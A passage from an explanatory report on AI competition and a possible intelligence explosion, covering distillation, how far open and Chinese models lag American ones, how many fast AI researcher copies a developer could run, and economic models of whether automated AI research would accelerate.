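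Distillation also loses some of the original model's ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The rival still needs a reasonably large model of its own, and it has to do much of the trial-and-error training that makes reasoning reliable in unfamiliar situations. Epoch AI tentatively guessed that distillation could let a developer get the same results with several times less compute, but wouldn't make up for having ten times less.

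80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Heffernan reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. It's hard to attribute the whole difference to distillation, because copied methods and a developer's own good ideas also let it do more with fewer chips. Thirteen months is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the lag if distillation stopped.

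### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the results also roughly measure China's lag. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* combined results from 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions at least partly private.

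| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking ability of open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models in five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
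| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because Epoch recalculated its index on many random resamples of the scores and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

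AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it that was not among the best at hacking even then, so "4 to 7 months" understates its lag. AISI put less weight on the network test because it had few such networks and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

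The trend is unclear as well. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking, but *How far behind are open models* found that the general lag had been growing since R1 appeared in January 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag might grow to as much as nine months, as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on its developers.

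The leading American developers are far closer to one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it in December, Google retook the lead in February 2026, and OpenAI retook it in March. None of the first three leads lasted more than about ten weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored within a point of the OpenAI model released on the same day. These margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it isn't clear that any of the three companies was really ahead. A company that reached human-level AI first would have to keep its methods from these rivals before it worried about a follower eight months behind.

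### What the lags miss

These measurements can make followers look closer than they are, partly because developers train towards well-known tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before seeing the results, found it about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 44% compared with 60% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages.

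Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced a similar disagreement in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, and noted that Kimi had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by the evaluation site Arena. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi on writing attacks that exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it did much worse than the best American models but better than GLM-5.2. Neither result is strong evidence about AI in general, since Arena ranks models by people's votes for the answers they prefer, and CAISI based Kimi's overall hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

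Some of the catching up is real, however. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argued that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich. Private tests can also underrate open models, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

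Another problem is that all these lags can be measured only after a rival catches up. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it, so an advance that nobody could match for two years would not count until the two years were over. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, level with a closed model released only 3.4 months before it, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach 60.

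The measurements also start from public release, and Mythos had still not been publicly released after four months of internal use. A follower that matched such a model six months after its release would be at least ten months behind what Anthropic had internally. The follower may also be holding back a better model, so the measured gap should be adjusted by the leader's delay minus the follower's. Open-weight developers probably wait less, since they have little reason to hold back a model they intend to give away, but evidence about their internal models is scarce.

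### If the developer stopped selling access

Withdrawing its best model from sale would mainly protect a developer against distillation. Rivals could no longer collect the model's answers, and a company like MiniMax could not switch to distilling each new version within a day. Rivals could still distil any weaker models the developer kept selling, but they would be learning from models it had already surpassed. Selling the best model only to a few trusted customers would help less, although the developer could watch a few customers more easily than millions.

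Keeping the model internal would reduce the risk of theft only slightly. There may be fewer copies to guard, because an internal model can run in fewer places than one sold through several cloud companies, but a state would have more reason to steal a system it couldn't buy. Employees could still leave and take what they knew to rivals, though their knowledge would go out of date sooner if AI was doing the research quickly.

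Rivals would make the same discoveries independently almost as fast unless the developer also hid what its system could do. The other leading companies have similar compute, work on the same problems, and have been matching one another within weeks without needing distillation. Ending sales might add months to the lag of developers with few chips, perhaps doubling it if the Institute for Progress is right about distillation. It would do much less to delay the two or three companies close enough to reach human-level AI soon after the first.

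## Running human-level systems fast and in many copies

A lead of a few weeks over close competitors matters much more if the leader can do years of research in that time. Step 3 of the argument is that the leader could do this by running very many copies of its system, each thinking much faster than a person.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguished three ways a machine could far outdo people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a copy of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together perform far better than anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer.

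A system that is only human-level gives its developer speed and numbers at first, and quality only later, if the research succeeds.

Serial speed is how quickly one system gets through a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so tokens per second is the obvious measure. In October 2025 Epoch AI put human thinking at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or roughly eight a second. By this measure, a model writing 100 tokens a second, a figure chosen for illustration, would think twelve times as fast as a person.

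A human-level model may need far more tokens than a person to do the same job. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, that would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours, so the model could be more than three times faster than a person or nearly three times slower, depending on the task. However, a system that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times a normal working week.

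A developer can much more easily use extra chips to run more copies of a system than to speed up each copy. With twice as many chips, it can run twice as many copies, but one copy won't finish a train of thought in half the time. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many conversations at once. Operators therefore usually run conversations in large groups, which produces more tokens in total but slows each conversation. A developer can use smaller groups to make each copy faster, but its chips then do less total work, and there is a limit to how much speed it can gain this way.

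Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites a guess that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each significantly more capable but only four times as fast.

### How many copies a developer could run

The number of copies is the inference compute a developer has, divided by the compute one worker needs. In tokens:

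$$\text{researchers} = \frac{\text{tokens the developer can generate in a day}}{\text{tokens needed for one researcher's day of work}}$$

Chan and colleagues made this calculation for OpenAI, which they estimated had enough inference compute for about 10 trillion tokens a day. They counted 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models had written that many on average in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. Using the low end of that range, they concluded that one developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers", whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

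The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to run its models. Those chips could do about $10^{25}$ operations a day, and GPT-5 needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on the number and length of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion and tried several ways of converting that into a number of workers.

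| Estimate | Daily supply | What one worker needs | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from human thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues, from AI research tasks | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, from the human brain | $10^{25}$ operations | $10^{15}$ operations a second | About 100,000 |

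Epoch AI combined the estimates from thinking speed and software tasks into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It included the brain figure only for comparison, because earlier writers had often used that method. The number of operations a brain performs is uncertain. Even 100,000 would be about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

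The estimate by Chan and colleagues depends most on the assumption that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. The first human-level system might be much bigger, or might have to think for much longer about each problem. If it needed a hundred times as much compute for a day's work, 20 million researchers would become 200,000, which is still a huge research staff. To reduce the number to thirty, the compute needed for a day's work would have to rise more than 600,000-fold.

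The estimate also assumes that the company uses all of its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers. If it used only a tenth, it would still have 2 million researchers on the central estimate, so it wouldn't have to close its public business.

Spending gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of human software work for $1 to $10. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, which is about $110 million a day. At GPT-5's prices, that daily spending would buy the equivalent of 1.4 million to 14 million eight-hour days of human work. Only part of the money goes on running models, which lowers the estimate, and public prices include a margin, which raises it, but the result is again in the millions.

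Current numbers look much smaller. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. But this figure counts agents running at once, rather than researchers' working days. An agent that wrote 100 tokens a second around the clock would produce 8.6 million tokens a day, or about 17 researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' figure. Under these made-up assumptions, 30,000 agents would do the work of about 500,000 researchers if each agent were as good as a researcher.

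Developers can already run a great many copies of their models, but those models are not yet human-level researchers. Anthropic said that none of the research work it measured was fully autonomous. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Losses from working in parallel

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of organisations with 100,000, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relates. That would be a thousandfold increase in labour. It would not make research a thousand times faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, and some steps can't start until others finish. Economists call these losses the stepping-on-toes effect and usually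 write

$$\text{research speed} \propto N^{\lambda}$$

where $N$ is the number of researchers working at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. To take two illustrative values below 1, a thousandfold workforce speeds research up about 32 times if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and only about 8 times if it is 0.3.

It's hard to say which value of $\lambda$ is right for AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, a field with a tenth as many researchers, and they think progress would slow dramatically. Progress would fall to about a third of its present speed if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and to half if it is 0.3. Both results are plausible, so the exercise doesn't narrow the range of $\lambda$ much.

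Measurement hasn't settled it either. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research and get a $\lambda$ of 1.40. Taken literally, this means a thousandfold workforce would work almost 16,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats 1 as the maximum. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from computing power. The estimates also rely on a crude count of researchers, the number of people publishing in each area.

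One reason to expect smaller losses with AI is that every copy of a model is equally able, whereas a human field that grows quickly has to take on less able people.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the formula itself, because it implies that with any $\lambda$ above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. He argues that a project can use only so many researchers at any moment, and that better tools for dividing and recombining work raise that limit. His example of such a tool is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

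Nobody knows how many agents can usefully work on AI research at once. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time, and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### Fewer copies, thinking faster

Serial speed is more valuable because researchers working in parallel lose some of their effort. A researcher who thinks thirty times as fast finishes each step before starting the next and doesn't duplicate anybody's work. If everything else kept pace, research would go thirty times as fast, and $N$ times as many researchers, each thinking $s$ times as fast, would speed it up by a factor of $s \times N^{\lambda}$.

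Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much thinking. The same amount of thinking has very different effects depending on how the company divides it:

| For each human researcher | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 30 | 8 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 164 | 83 |
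| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 900 | 900 |

These are illustrations, and the bottom row is probably unachievable because hardware limits how fast a single copy can run. But they show why a developer might accept less total output from its chips to get faster copies.

### Waiting for experiments

Everything else would not keep pace, though. A training run takes as long as it takes, however quickly the researcher thinks. If a share $w$ of the original working time goes on waiting and thinking becomes $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

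$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

By Amdahl's law, the time a researcher spends waiting limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project. If waiting takes up a fifth of the time at normal speed, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project about 3.6 times as fast. Thinking 100 times as fast makes it about 4.8 times as fast, and the researcher then spends 96% of the time waiting. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 5 times as fast.

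Coding has the same problem. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa considered a case in which half the time goes to work other than coding. If coding can't get ahead of that other work, faster coding can at most double output.

Work that AI doesn't speed up may be limiting progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers both employees' sense of their own productivity and the pace of model improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, but its models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the productivity estimate is accurate, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 2 when AI left a little under half of the work untouched.

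The figure of 12 is probably inaccurate. It came largely from informal Slack polls, and METR considered the answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also pointed out that one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

Copies can reduce some of the waiting by running several experiments at once, if there are enough chips, but they can't shorten an experiment whose steps depend on one another. There is a separate dispute about whether more thinking could make up for having less compute for experiments.

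Davidson and Houlden's own estimate is far below the 83 or 164 in the table. They expect their AI workforce to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8, while the compute for experiments stays constant. They based this on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific things such a workforce could do, and a simple economic formula. They admit it is a guess, but an eightfold speed-up from 900 times as much thinking seems more plausible than a 900-fold one.

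### Copies compared with a human team

A new human researcher needs years of education and then months to learn a project, while a new copy of an AI researcher can start with the same weights and working notes as an existing one. Copies can also exchange code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together when machines take over from people. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start a competitor, which would close one way that methods reach rivals.

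But copies also share their mistakes. If one copy overlooks a flaw in an experiment, a second copy checking the result may well overlook it too. A thousand copies may also favour the same few ideas, giving the company less variety than a thousand people would. For example, Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

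Running more copies may also fail to make up for lower ability. Chan and colleagues note that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If a developer's system is only as good as a typical skilled person, the decisive idea might be one that no copy would have, however many the developer ran. This would be much less of a problem for a system equal to the best human researchers.

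Developers could make copies less alike by training them differently or letting them learn from different work. Trammell thinks AI teams should eventually become more varied than human ones, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain. He considers current AI teams much less varied than human ones and calls this a severe limitation.

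## The feedback loop in AI research

A large AI workforce would speed up research even if it never grew or improved. In step 4 of the argument, the workforce's own discoveries also make it larger or more able. If AI researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computation, the developer can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Discovering a new drug doesn't add chemists in this way. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

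But discoveries get harder, because researchers usually make the easy ones first. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

### Why full automation does not guarantee an explosion

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's March 2025 report for Forethought gives a toy example in which no explosion follows. One AI system does all the research and writes one paper a month. After two papers it has doubled its own efficiency, so the same hardware can now run two systems.

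Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four systems write in four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing down even though no human is involved and the workforce keeps doubling.

Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on. Because the workforce doubles each time, the doublings speed up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, and slow down if it grows by more.

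*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good. He may well have been right that each machine could design a better one, but it doesn't follow that each improvement comes sooner than the last or that the improvements stay large.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how economies produce new ideas. Applied to AI research, it is

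$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling $A$ halves the computation needed for a given AI capability. The left-hand side is how fast $A$ is rising, and $L$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much researchers lose by working in parallel, as in the formula for research speed above. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If $\beta$ were zero, the same staff could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year for ever.

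Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The equation divides labour, $L^{\lambda}$, by difficulty, $A^{\beta}$. If the staff stays the same size, $A^{\beta}$ keeps growing while $L^{\lambda}$ doesn't, so progress slows. A human research field therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

Now let AI systems replace all the researchers, and keep the number of chips fixed. The number of AI researchers that the chips can run is proportional to their efficiency, so $L = kA$ for some constant $k$. Putting this into the equation gives

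$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as $A$ rises, and progress accelerates. If $\lambda$ is smaller, progress fades. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long. The table shows the doubling times for two hypothetical cases, both with a first doubling of four months.

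| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Time to become 32 times as efficient | 15 months | 27 months |
| Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient | 23 months | 81 months |

The two cases differ little at first, so it would be hard to tell from the first two or three doublings which one was happening, especially if the measurements were noisy.

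In the accelerating case, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that any number of doublings fits into 31 months. Taken literally, the equation makes efficiency infinite at that point. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes this will happen. He also shows that the infinite result depends on treating research as continuous. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, growth can keep accelerating, but efficiency can't become infinite by any date. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$, so his r would be 1.2 in the left-hand column, where the usual r is 1.5. Both versions cross 1 at the same point.

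A fading loop can still produce a lot of progress. Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month and ignores the losses from parallel work. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think AI now improves by very roughly that much each year from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

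### What the equation leaves out about intelligence

The step from $A$ to $L$ is easiest to justify when the improvement lowers the cost of running a model, because the developer can run more copies. It is harder to justify when the improvement lowers the cost of training, because the developer would probably train a more capable model rather than the same model more cheaply, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, but call this assumption questionable.

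Forethought handles this by counting a gain in ability as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This keeps the equation simple, but r in this broader sense is hard to measure because the historical data mostly record computation saved.

Ord thinks a model of this kind describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI workforce could work on becoming more intelligent instead, and presumably would when that was more productive. This argument is reasonable as far as the equation goes, but a real workforce could fall short of the equation for lack of computing power or data.

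### Estimating r

The equation also suggests how to measure r before AI has automated anything. Suppose that research labour and efficiency have both been growing at steady rates. For efficiency to keep growing steadily, $L^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ have to grow equally fast, which means

$$\lambda \, g_L = \beta \, g_A \quad\text{and so}\quad r = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

where $g_L$ and $g_A$ are the two growth rates. So r is the number of times efficiency doubles while research effort doubles once. In image recognition, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. If research effort had doubled every 12 months over the same period, r would have been 12 divided by 9, or about 1.3.

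Epoch AI's actual method was more elaborate, and it used the number of people publishing in each field as its measure of effort. Forethought collected the results:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a standard type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a way of finding the best allocation of resources) | 1.1 |

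Computer vision is probably the best guide, although its range is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. The programs for chess, logic and linear programming mostly don't use deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measures how much training data the system needs rather than how much computation.

Eth and Davidson also made a much rougher estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical family of algorithms had improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which implies an r of 4. They then raised their estimate for AI because the data leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as better tools and prompts, and don't fully count new abilities. They thought each omission might double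 r. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later produced central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies entirely above 1. The evidence leans towards acceleration because all three central estimates exceed 1, but it would not be surprising if the loop faded.

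These estimates have errors in both directions. As with $\lambda$, some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips, which would make r too high for a developer whose supply of chips is fixed. Leaving out later improvements makes r too low. Counting authors could bias r in either direction, because people in neighbouring fields also contribute ideas, and their number may be growing faster or slower than the number of people in the field itself.

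Another problem is that economists have mostly tested equations of this kind on industries that grow by a few percent a year. Nobody has seen how they perform when the research workforce grows a thousandfold in a year, and better data from the past wouldn't show it.

Whatever r is now, it can't stay above 1 forever. There is a limit to how good an AI a fixed set of chips can run, and r has to fall to zero as software nears that limit. Forethought points out that r is therefore more likely to still be above 1 if full automation comes soon, because people will have used up fewer of the possible improvements by then.

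### How quickly progress could accelerate

Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. The growth rate is ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, a recent estimate of the present pace, those doublings take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

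The projection holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. It also depends heavily on the implausibly high value of $\lambda$. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If r stays the same and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the difference is only 0.14, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 44 months instead of 17. Efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 15 million, compared with roughly 370 in the original calculation, so the software might well reach its limits first.

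However, the calculation starts from today's pace of software progress, and a developer that had just acquired millions of AI researchers would presumably start much faster. If software progress were eight times as fast from the first day, which is Davidson and Houlden's median guess, every period in the calculation would be an eighth as long, and the 17 months would become about two.

Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 simulation tries to include more of these factors. In their model, AI labour and experimental compute jointly produce software progress, and the amount of compute never changes. This weakens the loop, because more labour is worth less without more experiments. If $\alpha$ is labour's weight in producing research, the condition for acceleration becomes

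$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta} > 1$$

In the earlier example, where $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 lowers r from 1.5 to 0.9, so progress fizzles out instead of exploding.

The simulation needs three inputs. The first is the initial speed-up from replacing the human researchers with AI. The second is the starting value of r, which is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjustments for fixed compute and for AI becoming smarter. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden put at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of between a million and 10 quadrillion.

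Davidson and Houlden estimated this ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. Thirty years of life is about $10^{9}$ seconds, so at $10^{15}$ brain operations a second, a person needs about $10^{24}$ operations to become a productive adult. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes $10^{28}$ operations, training could become ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning. The remaining orders of magnitude come from improvements on human learning, such as better data and learning methods. They say this part involves a fair amount of guesswork and that the uncertainty is massive.

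In each run of the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden drew the inputs at random from their ranges many times and counted the outcomes:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

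These years of progress include the gains that normally come from adding chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has lately supplied half of all AI progress, so three years of overall progress would take six years' worth of software progress alone. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from the first version of ChatGPT.

The feedback loop contributes less to these results than one might expect. At the median values, software progress starts at eight times its usual pace. If it stayed at that pace for a year without accelerating, the developer would get eight years of software progress, equal to four years of AI progress overall. The first row of the table mainly requires that progress not slow down too soon. If r starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so the median case accelerates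 briefly and then slows.

For AI to make ten years of progress in one year, software would have to improve at an average of 20 times its usual pace. That would take an unusually large initial speed-up or a feedback loop that stays strong for a long time. The ceiling on software improvement would also have to be at least ten orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden think this is plausible but unlikely, and they rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless AI finds a radically different way to make progress.

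Other forecasters are well outside this range or near its edges. Bostrom thought a transition of days or weeks was plausible. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion based on software alone would last beyond one order of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance that events would move faster than the median forecast of AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025.

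The simulation combines guesses, and Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out any growth in computing power after automation. But it assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, and people who reject that assumption will expect much less progress.

### A more general condition

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies only once AI does all the research, and only if doubling efficiency exactly doubles effective labour. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to derive a condition that needs neither assumption. The elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which the first rises when the second rises by 1%.

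Write $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which efficiency improves and $C$ for the capability of the AI systems. Progress feeds back on itself in two ways. Existing efficiency makes further improvement easier or harder, whoever is doing the research. It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do better research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path and add the paths together. Progress accelerates without any outside help if

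$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

In Jones's equation with full automation, the first term is $1-\beta$ and the second is $\lambda$. Their sum exceeds 1 when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, which is the same condition as before.

If every research input acts through a single total, $R$, for research effort, the same inequality can be rearranged as a product:

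$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The fraction is the return to research, which corresponds to r. The next term is how much total research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the last is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Using the simple condition means assuming that the last two terms multiply to 1.

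If AI does only some of the research, a 10% gain in efficiency might add only 5% to research effort. The last two terms then multiply to 0.5, and the return to research has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If more capable systems add much more to research than their number alone accounts for, the last two terms might multiply to 1.5, and a return of 0.7 would be enough. Progress could therefore accelerate while people still do part of the work, or fade even after a developer has automated all of it.

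The product also separates the quantities that researchers could measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider the middle term the hardest to measure, because it requires knowing how much real research a given gain in AI ability produces. Companies could help by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI workers. In this version, the return to research counts all of those inputs, weighted by spending, so it isn't interchangeable with estimates of r that count only researchers. A rough calibration to 2026 data put the whole loop below the threshold, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

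Any of these elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the loop is strong for a while and then weakens because AI has improved only part of the process. Suppose two kinds of computation each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI is good at making only one of them cheaper. Even if AI eliminated that cost, the total would fall only by half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

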